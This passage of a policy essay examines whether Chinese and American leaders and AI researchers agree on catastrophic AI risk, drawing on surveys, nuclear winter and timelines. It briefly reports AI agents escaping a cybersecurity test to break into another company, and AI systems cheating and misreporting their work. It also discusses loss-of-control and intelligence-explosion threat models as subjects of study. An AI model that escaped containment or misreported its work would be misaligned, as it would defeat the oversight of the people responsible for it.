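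Experts' writings are only indirect evidence of what Chinese leaders think. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reasonably argues that intellectual leaders shape Chinese policy, so their views hint at where it may go. But censorship affects which views reach print. Vuori mentions scholars who disappeared from public view after a hostile public reaction to their argument that China should unilaterally give up its nuclear weapons. A scientist's interview in the *People's Daily* therefore shows that the party tolerates the opinion, though silence on a subject shows very little.

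Private meetings have similar limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* recounts that Americans who travelled to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control came back convinced that the two sides had a common cause. But their hosts had agreed to talk about that subject, so they were probably more concerned about it than most Chinese officials.

### The two capitals side by side

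The two governments have not settled on a name for their talks. After the Beijing summit in May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced an "intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term, but Mint reported that the ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". A few days earlier, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had used an even vaguer label.

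A more important difference concerns "human control". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives each side's account of what they agreed. Bessent said that people should take part in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The quoted passage does not mention the military.

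Bessent's version is about what governments choose to delegate, and a government can honour it simply by keeping an officer in charge of the weapon. Xi and Joe Biden made the same kind of agreement in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, quotes this wording in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). But a rule about delegation doesn't address a system that bypasses its operators. Xinhua's wording could cover that case, but it is so vague that it could cover almost anything.

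| | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Danger named | Loss of control, misuse, exclusion from the technology | Hacking and weapons misuse, falling behind China |
| What is threatened | Human well-being in speeches; public order and party rule in binding rules | American security and the American lead |
| Cause | Flawed systems, malicious users, countries that hoard technology | Foreign adversaries, criminals, reckless companies |
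| Acceptable remedy | Monitoring, rules made through the UN, wider access to AI | Staying ahead, voluntary testing, alerts about serious incidents |
| What each refuses | Limits that keep China behind in the name of security | Safeguards that cost the United States its lead |
| Name for the talks | Intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence | Super Intelligence Dialogue |

Beijing and Washington could agree completely about the danger of AI and still reject each other's solutions. Beijing's remedy includes access to technology, but Bessent said at the time of the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Washington's remedy is a lead over China, which Beijing regards as part of the problem.

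Chinese and American leaders come closest to agreeing on misuse by criminals and terrorists. Bessent said in May that he wanted to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", and Xi has called for measures against malicious use. This is the easiest danger to agree about, probably because neither government has to restrain its own laboratories much to act on it. There is also some movement on the harder subject of human control. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

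GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, is more hopeful. It argues that an American legislator and a Chinese regulator would use different vocabularies but recognise the same worry about systems that their operators cannot predict or control. This is probably right for specialists and technical officials, but it is much less clear for the two presidents, since one has dismissed the worry and the other has expressed it in ambiguous words.

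### Scoring the Chinese side and the agreement between the two

The test for leaders is whether Xi has made a sacrifice because AI endangers everyone. There is no public evidence that he has. He has not halted a Chinese model, slowed the release of open models or offered inspectors access to Chinese laboratories. Founding the new organisation in Shanghai does not count, because it gives China influence.

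Xi gets further than Trump on the four levels of agreement set out earlier. He says the danger exists. He also talks about keeping AI under human control without suggesting that only American systems could escape it, which comes close to accepting that everyone is in danger. There is no evidence that he would rather have both sides hold back than have China catch up. His objection to American security measures suggests that he doubts Washington's sincerity, so he is unlikely to expect the United States to match Chinese restraint.

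The Chinese half of the condition is therefore not met (low confidence). Confidence is lower than for the American half because more of the evidence comes from speeches, and because a Chinese leader can secretly order a step that requires sacrifice more easily than an American president can.

The condition that the two leaders agree is also not met, since neither half of it is. We have medium confidence that it is not fully met, because the American failure is enough to establish that. Our confidence that it is not even partly met is low, because that also requires the Chinese grade to be right. If Xi turned out to have made a real sacrifice in private, the condition would be partly met, and the main obstacle would be in Washington.

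## How much scientific agreement is needed

In November, Trump told an interviewer that the risk of AI destroying humanity was less real than people claim. He would find that harder to say if nearly all specialists disagreed with him. But scientists can agree about one part of a danger and disagree about the rest. A leader who hears that "the experts are divided" seldom learns which parts they disagree about.

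The condition on science requires agreement on the mechanism and seriousness of the harm, but not on what to do about it. In climate science, physicists worked out in the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and few now dispute this. They took far longer to agree on the size of the effect. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and researchers hardly narrowed that range for the next forty years. Scientists who accept both the mechanism and the range still disagree about remedies, such as whether to build nuclear power stations, and leaders often treat this kind of disagreement as if it were about the danger.

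### How specialists reach leaders

The specialists in what Peter Haas calls an epistemic community share values, standards for judging evidence, a view of what causes a problem and a policy they want adopted. In his account, governments that turn to them for advice give them posts in ministries and delegations, where they draft the options that leaders choose from. Haas's best-known case was pollution in the Mediterranean. Algeria at first treated environmental rules as a rich country's concern, much as China did in 1972, but came to support them after its own marine scientists gained a role in policy.

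When two rival states are involved, the network of scientists has to reach both governments. The Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, for example, knew many American arms-control scientists and advised Mikhail Gorbachev.

Opponents can block this route by persuading leaders that experts are still undecided. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". The industry only had to keep the dangers of smoking in dispute, because officials who are waiting for an answer rarely act. In 1984 three American physicists founded the George C. Marshall Institute to defend Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme, and the institute later disputed the evidence on global warming. However, honest critics can make the same arguments as paid ones, and an objection may be correct whatever its funder's motive.

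### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is a close precedent for warnings about AI because American and Soviet scientists warned of it in the early 1980s, when nobody had seen it or could safely test it. The main study, published in *Science* in December 1983, is known as TTAPS after its authors, Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan.

They began with an imagined war, of 5,000 megatons in the main case, and estimated how much smoke and dust it would produce. They then worked out how long the particles would stay in the air, how much sunlight would get through, and how cold the ground would become. In the main case, land in the northern hemisphere cooled to between −15 and −25°C and stayed below freezing for months. A war of only 100 megatons aimed at cities was nearly as bad, because burning cities make so much soot.

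The TTAPS team calculated temperatures by treating the atmosphere as a single column of air above dry land. They left out winds, seasons and the heat stored in the oceans, and acknowledged that the oceans would reduce the cooling. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado used a three-dimensional model that included all of these. In 1986 they reported an average summer cooling of about 12°C in the northern mid-latitudes, where the TTAPS figures implied roughly 35°C, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn".

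The revised estimate predicted less cooling, but still enough to cause a catastrophe. A summer 12°C colder than normal would ruin harvests across the regions that grow much of the world's grain, and an international study in 1985 had already concluded that famine could kill more people than the explosions. Critics nonetheless treated the lower estimate as a refutation. Scientists still disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues ran a modern climate model and found severe cooling lasting about a decade. A Los Alamos team argued in 2018 that a war between India and Pakistan would cause much less cooling than Robock's group expected.

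Soviet scientists studied nuclear winter from the start. Vladimir Aleksandrov, who had spent time with climate modellers in Colorado, and Georgiy Stenchikov ran a three-dimensional model in Moscow in 1983 and also found drastic cooling. Soviet and American scientists presented their results together that autumn, partly over a satellite link. Their agreement was less independent than it looked, since the Soviet team had borrowed American modelling work. Still, each government could hear the warning from its own academy of sciences instead of having to trust a rival.

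It is disputed whether the warning of nuclear winter changed what Reagan or Gorbachev did. In February 1985 Reagan told the *New York Times* that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war could have no winner because it would wipe out the earth as we know it, and he recalled the summer that failed after a volcanic eruption in the 1800s. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the American and Soviet models had been a great stimulus to act. Reagan's remark is good evidence that the idea reached him. Gorbachev was speaking well over a decade after the events, when he had reason to present himself as having listened to scientists.

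Reagan and Gorbachev also had other motives. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years and announced his missile-defence plan seven months before Sagan publicised nuclear winter. Gorbachev needed to cut military spending. The treaty they signed in 1987 abolished one class of missile and left tens of thousands of warheads. Sagan had argued for cutting arsenals below the level at which a war could cause nuclear winter, perhaps 500 to 2,000 warheads, but neither government adopted that target. In 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence.

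By the test used here, nuclear winter partly met the condition. Specialists agreed that smoke could block sunlight and cool the ground, but not on how severe the cooling would be. That was enough agreement for two leaders to take the idea seriously, but probably not to determine what they did.

### What AI researchers think

The largest recent evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its *FAQ* lists surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group emailed 19,874 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

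Researchers gave a median probability of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. In the previous round, in October 2023, the general question drew a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Individual answers in 2023 ranged from 0 to 100 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), so the median does not show how much respondents disagreed.

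Survey estimates of AI risk depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gave different versions to different groups in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. People asked about extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance gave a median of 5 percent, while those asked only about extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control AI gave 10 percent. The second outcome is included in the first and cannot be more likely, so at least some respondents were reacting to the vividness of the description. In the 2024 round, asking about "every occupation" instead of "every task" shifted the expected date of full automation by 56 years.

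Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions presupposed the doomers' outlook, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The response rate was also low, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. If they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 51 percent who gave at least a one-in-ten chance would still represent about 34 percent of those invited. The sample probably also errs in the other direction. The survey team thinks it includes too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. In interviews with 25 researchers in 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found academics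 more sceptical of explosive growth than people in those companies.

Other surveys that seem to contradict this one mostly ask a different question. When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3 percent put existential risk first, according to Portfolio. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam presents this result as evidence that few of them worry about it. But a person can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still name disinformation first, because it is already here. AI Impacts found a similar pattern, with about 83 percent of respondents substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

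*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who revised their answers over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk to have more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. However, the survey's definition of catastrophe included losses above $100 billion, which one bad cyberattack could cause. The experts also disagreed about priorities. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, were among the top three concerns of only 26.8 percent of them, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

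Since the summer of 2026, some specialists have given much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half without giving a date, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). These specialists have unusual access to the systems, but they chose to speak, so their estimates are weak evidence of what their colleagues think. The best recent poll, conducted by Cybernews in October, asked only 103 researchers whether a self-improving AI could plausibly pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent found this very plausible, 33.3 percent somewhat plausible, and only 7.8 percent not plausible at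 all.

### What leading specialists have jointly signed

The statement with the broadest support is also the vaguest. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They could all sign partly because it gives no probability and recommends no policy.

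The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 is the closest equivalent in AI to the UN climate panel's reports. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, chaired it, and more than a hundred experts contributed. They describe how AI might escape control and the evidence for this, and acknowledge that experts differ widely on how likely it is. They recommend no policy, but they describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may choose useless rules if they act early and may be too late if they wait for proof. The contributors include the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, who have warned of catastrophe, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of such warnings. All four could contribute to the same report only because it describes the disagreement without trying to resolve it.

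In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) went further. Its 22 authors include Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper examines a loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which enlarge the research workforce again. If this loop compressed years of progress into months, the result would be an intelligence explosion.

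Whether the loop speeds up depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. *r* is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research done on it doubles. If *r* is 1.2, one doubling of research makes the automated workforce about 2.3 times as large. The next doubling needs twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about 87 percent of the time the last one took. If *r* is 0.7, the workforce grows only 1.6 times and the next doubling takes 23 percent longer, so progress slows. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

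They are careful about the last condition. The explosion may be impossible if experiments need ever more computing power as models grow, and the evidence on that is mixed. Shortages of data, tasks that AI cannot do, and training runs that take months could also slow the loop. They judge that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start the explosion. They agree on a mechanism and the stakes but give no probability of catastrophe.

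Pachocki and Clark add to the paper's credibility because they see evidence that outsiders cannot, but they also detract from it because their companies may gain if investors believe the technology is about to become enormously powerful. Bengio and Hinton have no comparable product to sell. None of the authors works at a Chinese institution, although they arranged a Chinese translation. In that respect the paper is weaker than the joint work on nuclear winter, because Beijing has to rely on scientists in rival countries and their allies.

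### Where the sceptics disagree

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for computing with Bengio and Hinton and led AI research at Meta for years. Gary Marcus is a psychologist and a longtime critic of language models. Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. These four disagree with the warnings, and with one another, on different points, though the press often groups them together.

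| | LeCun | Marcus | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Language models cannot reach human level; other designs can | Language models reason unreliably and need combining with other methods | "Superintelligence" is a poor guide to what AI can do in the world |
| Speed | Gradual, with no sudden event | Slower than companies claim | Decades, because organisations adopt technology slowly |
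| Controllability | Engineers can build in goals and limits | Doubtful, since unreliable systems are hard to control | Achievable with monitoring, restricted access and ordinary security |
| Remedy | Regulate uses, keep research open | A strong regulator and international rules | Make society resilient; avoid limiting who may build AI |

Marcus is the clearest example of a sceptic whose views leaders could misuse. He doubts that today's methods lead to superintelligence, but he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. An official who cited these doubts as a reason to do nothing would be ignoring his views on remedies.

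The main reply to doubts about capability is that the research loop needs an AI that is good at AI research, not one with every human ability. Chan and colleagues point out that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, while those in 2023 managed only tasks that take a few seconds. They concede that the systems still cheat and misreport their work, and that better benchmark results don't always raise real productivity. Even if LeCun is right that language models have a ceiling, the loop might still begin if those models helped researchers find the better design he expects.

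Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case about speed. A hospital may take years to adopt a tool that a laboratory built in a week. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who fear a race, grant in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production. But the AI companies adopt their own tools at once, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent fast progress inside them. The dispute is whether a system that improves very quickly inside a laboratory could do irreversible harm before the rest of the economy has changed much.

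Both sides can also use the evidence on control to support their view. In July some of OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues treat the incident as a warning about more capable systems, while sceptics can treat it as a containment failure that better security could have prevented. The incident shows that agents can escape weak containment, but not whether strong containment would hold a much more capable system.

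The two sides agree more about remedies than their dispute suggests. As a first step, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how far they have automated their research. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour transparency, and they oppose concentrating the technology in a few hands. Chan and colleagues share some of that concern, and warn that a government could abuse controls on AI development to slow every company except its favourite. The two sides disagree about rules that would limit the pace of development or halt it. The wider field is also divided on pace. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 percent of respondents preferred faster global progress over the next five years, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent something slower.

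### Does disagreement block action?

How much agreement a leader needs depends on how much harm restraint would do. Suppose restraint would halve the chance of catastrophe, and the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as that harm. Restraint is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 2 percent. A scientist who says 5 percent and one who says 50 percent disagree greatly about the danger, but should give the same advice. Even the 3 percent that IDM reports from an earlier forecasting tournament would be enough. If the catastrophe is only ten times as bad as the harm from restraint, the chance has to exceed 20 percent. Somewhere between 26 and 51 percent of AI Impacts' respondents would then favour restraint, and disagreement would matter a great deal. These calculations assume that restraint works, which some sceptics deny.

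The level of scientific agreement does not seem to have decided how states responded to ozone depletion or climate change. They signed the ozone treaty before the science was settled, but they have done too little about climate change even though its science has long been settled. The Pentagon's use of nuclear winter to justify missile defence also suggests that other factors matter, because officials used a new scientific claim to support a policy they already had.

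Trump's conduct fits that pattern. He called an AI takeover a hoax in the same month that Hinton, Bengio and the others published their paper, and he reportedly objected that China would gain if America slowed down. There is no sign that he had weighed LeCun's argument against Hinton's. Expert disagreement is probably more an excuse for his policy than a cause of it, and a stronger consensus alone would be unlikely to change that policy.

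Disagreement among scientists could matter more in the Senate, where many members have no settled view of AI. A senator under pressure from an AI company can vote against a treaty and point to a respected scientist who thinks the danger is remote. If most of the sceptics changed their minds, that vote would be harder to defend. In China, scientists' warnings also have to reach Xi through advisers the party trusts, and outsiders can't see how many of the warnings get through.

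### Scoring AI

The condition on scientific agreement is partly met (medium confidence). Most researchers appear to accept that advanced AI could escape control or improve itself, and very few call this impossible. The evidence for this agreement is weaker than it looks, because the Cybernews poll was small and respondents could have had any route to disaster in mind when they answered the main AI Impacts question.

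The other half of the test is whether most specialists accept that the harm is serious, and they still disagree widely. About half of those who answered the AI Impacts survey gave catastrophe at least a one-in-ten chance, a risk that would be intolerable for an aircraft or a power station. But others gave it almost no chance, and fewer than half were seriously concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers date from December 2024, before the most capable agents and the incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

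More research could settle some factual questions in the dispute, such as whether limits on computing power would stall the loop and how much of their own research the companies have automated. Chan and colleagues say that much of the evidence is available only inside those companies, and no government yet requires them to report it in full.

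## Imminence and the difficulty of acting before harm is visible

A scientist may convince a president that a technology is dangerous without convincing him that he has to act this year. Convincing him to act that soon depends largely on imminence, which is how soon a harm would arrive if it arrived at all. Imminence differs from probability (how likely the harm is) and severity (how bad it would be). *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) gives the example of asteroids. A large one will eventually hit the earth and destroy most life unless somebody prevents it, but we almost certainly have thousands of years to prepare. Winter flu is the reverse, since it comes every year and most people recover.

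People often confuse the three when they talk about AI. Someone who expects AI to do a scientist's job by 2028 is making a claim about timing, and could consistently think the result will be harmless. Specialists who agree on the date may still disagree about whether catastrophe is likely.

A leader also has to compare how soon the harm would come with how long a remedy would take. Farrand's *Promising security, delivering dependency* describes how the European Union presented access to computer chips as a matter of survival, although the capacity to make them takes years to build. A danger can therefore seem too distant to worry a leader when there is already too little time to prepare a remedy.

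### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, explained why governments tend to act late. They can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road, for example, before they began to clean them up.

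*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling list some of his remedies: governments can keep several technical options open, prefer designs whose mistakes are easy to correct, and avoid depending on a few very large and specialised installations. The AI industry has mostly done the opposite, with a handful of companies training similar models in enormous data centres. When a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can reverse that decision either.

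Regulation has a better record than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as by burning fuel. They also did well with civil aviation and, more controversially, nuclear power, where a few competent organisations run the dangerous systems and can build in several layers of protection. They had more trouble with newly discovered causes of harm, with risks that depend heavily on how people and governments respond, and with broad, loosely defined capabilities.

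AI has all three of the difficult features. It shares one helpful feature with nuclear power, which is that few companies can train the most advanced models. But letting a technology spread and regulating it later works only if the early damage is reversible, and those who warn of losing control of AI think the damage might not be.

Governments could ease the dilemma by agreeing early on rules that take effect only when an AI system gains a specified capability. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of work by the governance scholar Matthijs Maas, reports that he doubts governments can usefully ban particular AI techniques and would focus instead on what systems can do. For instance, two governments could agree now on what to do if a model became able to copy itself across networks, even if they disagree about when that will happen.

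AI may soon become harder to control. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that early design choices for the internet shaped later security problems, and warns that the opportunity to set up effective rules for AI may not last. In June 2026 the US government could still take two leading models off the market in a day, so AI was not yet as entrenched as nuclear weapons had become. But that took only a letter to one company, and stopping the whole industry would be much harder.

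### How small risks become permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, January 2026) uses the dilemma to explain part of the bomb's history, since governments had built their defences around the weapon before most people agreed that it endangered everyone. The rest of the explanation is that many people credit nuclear weapons with preventing large wars. If they are right, the weapons make such wars rarer but far worse. Rare disasters get less attention than they deserve, even when they could be apocalyptic. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener named this the "tragedy of the uncommons".

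Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war, *p*, is 1 percent and independent from year to year. The chance of at least one war in *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 4 percent over a four-year presidential term, 40 percent over fifty years and 63 percent over a century. Each president has odds of 24 to 1 of finishing a term without a nuclear war, but the chance of a war during a dozen consecutive terms is nearly 40 percent.

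The 1 percent annual risk of nuclear war is only an illustration, although Rendall thinks the real figure is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does little to narrow the estimate, because even at 1 percent a year there would be about a 45 percent chance of eighty years without one.

*Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2023) notes that the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe rises and falls with crises, and that John F. Kennedy put it at between a third and a half during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The paper also cites the political scientist Joseph Nye's counterexample to the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain in the long run. If the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a fifth every year, the total for all time is only about 5 percent. (The paper gives the yearly fall as 80 percent, but that would make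 the total little more than 1 percent.) Catastrophe is therefore close to certain in the long run only if leaders never find a way to keep reducing the risk.

They have little incentive to try. Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded" good because people alive now enjoy its benefits, while most of the expected harm falls on later generations. Voters don't press them either. In a 1980s survey at the University of New Hampshire, 44 percent of students gave nuclear war at least an even chance of happening before 2000, and 88 percent did not expect or want to survive it. More than half were involved in social and political causes such as human rights and conservation, but only 12 percent were involved in anything directly related to nuclear war.

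Short time horizons only partly explain why leaders accept the risk of nuclear war. Great-power wars have averaged about two a century, or roughly an 8 percent chance in each four-year term. Suppose nuclear weapons halve that chance but make any such war nuclear, killing 5 billion people instead of 50 million. The expected deaths in a single term rise from about 4 million to about 200 million. A leader who counted deaths would reject that trade-off even if she cared only about her own term, but one who considered only the likelihood of war would accept it. In an experiment that Rendall cites, people treated an eightfold difference in deaths between two wars as if it were only a doubling, so leaders may well judge by likelihood alone.

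### Does AI fit the pattern?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as some condition does, so the total risk from nuclear arsenals grows the longer they exist. A transition risk comes from a single change and ends once people get through it safely. Many people think of superintelligent AI as a transition risk, because they expect its makers either to bring it under control or to fail.

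If they are right, the bomb is a poor analogy for AI. Waiting would not by itself add to the danger, and might give engineers time to prepare. A president who expected the transition before she left office would have a selfish reason to be careful, because she couldn't leave the consequences to a successor.

The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung argue that making AI safe may be a long and messy process with no clear finish. Every new model might then carry a small risk. If that risk were 0.5 percent and companies released twenty such models, the total risk would be about 9.5 percent, although no single release would look reckless. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligence, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays several times as much as the last, but the top rung kills everybody, and nobody knows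 where it is.

AI seems closer to this series of gambles than to a single passage through danger, since companies already release models every few months. A run of safe releases can also make people careless. NASA officials worried less about small flaws in the space shuttle with each successful flight, until *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. The main difference from nuclear weapons is how quickly the risk accumulates. Twenty releases could fit into one four-year presidential term, so on these illustrative figures a president would face as much risk in one term as nuclear weapons pose in about ten years.

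### Do leaders believe that the world can end?

Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue instead that the obstacle is how people think about time. In their view, modern states depend on the idea that history has no end. Medieval Christians expected the world to end, and rulers used that common fate to justify empires that claimed authority over everyone. Independent states could become the normal form of government only once people stopped expecting the world to end. Absolutist France banned apocalyptic prophecies.

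On this account, a warning that a technology could destroy humanity revives the idea that all people share a common fate, and with it the argument for some authority above the state. Leaders of sovereign states resist by treating the danger as something the present order can live with indefinitely, which the two scholars call "eternalizing" a threat. Some leaders deny that the worst could happen, while others trust a technical solution, as Ronald Reagan did with missile defence.

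If Rendall is right that people procrastinate, leaders can be expected to act once a harm is close. If Uchaev and Kvartalnov are right, leaders will find new reasons to think that the existing order can cope. Trump's statements fit the second prediction, since he has called an AI takeover a hoax and said that the Justice Department can manage the risk. But he would say the same things if he simply thought the danger was small.

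Mikhail Gorbachev is harder for the theory to explain. He led a sovereign superpower and, according to Rendall, made overtures to the West partly because he was deeply concerned about nuclear war. The theory may also apply less well to China. Uchaev and Kvartalnov acknowledge that their historical evidence comes from Christian, Muslim and Jewish societies, and that imperial China combined universal rule with a belief in endless time.

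### Climate change as a test

Climate change helps test the two explanations because its effects became visible gradually. Scientists and officials at a 1988 conference in Toronto compared its possible consequences to those of nuclear war and called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The following year, 24 governments signed the Hague Declaration, which proposed a UN authority that could sometimes act on the climate without unanimous agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union and China did not sign. In the 1992 climate convention, governments accepted no binding cuts and reaffirmed their sovereignty.

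Uchaev and Kvartalnov treat the negotiations of 1987 to 1992 as a case of eternalizing. Later events partly support this view. Floods and heatwaves have made the harm much easier to see, but yearly global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement in 2015, so governments did more as the harm approached. But they let each country choose its own target and set no penalty for missing it, which left sovereignty intact.

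An economist could explain the same record without any theory of time. Each country pays for its own emissions cuts but shares the benefit with everyone, so each prefers that the others go first. Climate change is therefore evidence against the simple idea that leaders act once harm is visible, but it doesn't show that Uchaev and Kvartalnov have correctly explained why leaders delay.

McDonald's *Emergency measures* finds that the governments leading the war on terror justified and took exceptional measures against terrorism but not against climate change. Timing may explain the difference, since an attack could come at any moment while the worst warming was decades away. But terrorism also involves an enemy that governments can pursue, so having someone to blame may matter as much as timing.

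In an article on nuclear deterrence and climate inaction, summarised in IFSH's *False Twins* (2025), Franziska Staerk argues that climate damage is increasingly observable, while the future victims of nuclear war seem remote and hypothetical. AI falls between the two, because AI agents have already caused visible harm but nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control. A leader waiting for clear evidence might have years of warning, as with the climate, or almost none, as with a nuclear war.

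### When forecasters expect advanced AI

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than twenty years, partly because the forecasters have different events in mind.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
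| Metaculus, easier question | One system passes a set of language, maths and game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | One system also passes a long conversation test and assembles a model with a robot | October 2032 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | AI builds its own successor without people | About 30 percent by 2027, 60 percent by the end of 2028 |

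The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. It defines a "strong professional" as someone better than 90 percent of people in the occupation. The dates are medians and assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80 percent likely. A system could automate AI research decades before it met the "strong professional" standard in law, medicine and everything else. The institute has also said that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

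The table's dates from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, are forecasts as of late July 2026 for when AI will pass specific tests. Passing those tests would not prove that a system could run a company or escape a company's control. OpenAI's date is a goal, and the company benefits when investors expect rapid progress.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. METR, which measures this length, found that a model it tested in March succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. A working month is roughly 160 hours, or 3.3 doublings more, so if the trend held, AI would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027. This projection is uncertain because METR considers its measurements above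 16 hours unreliable. Even if it is right, a system that fails half the time would still need supervision.

The forecasts most relevant to a rapid loop of AI research mostly fall before January 2029, when Trump's term ends, though none of the forecasts here is a date for catastrophe. Xi has no term limit, and China's current five-year plan runs to 2030. If the shorter forecasts are right, neither leader can count on leaving the problem to a successor.

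### Why a short timeline can speed up the race

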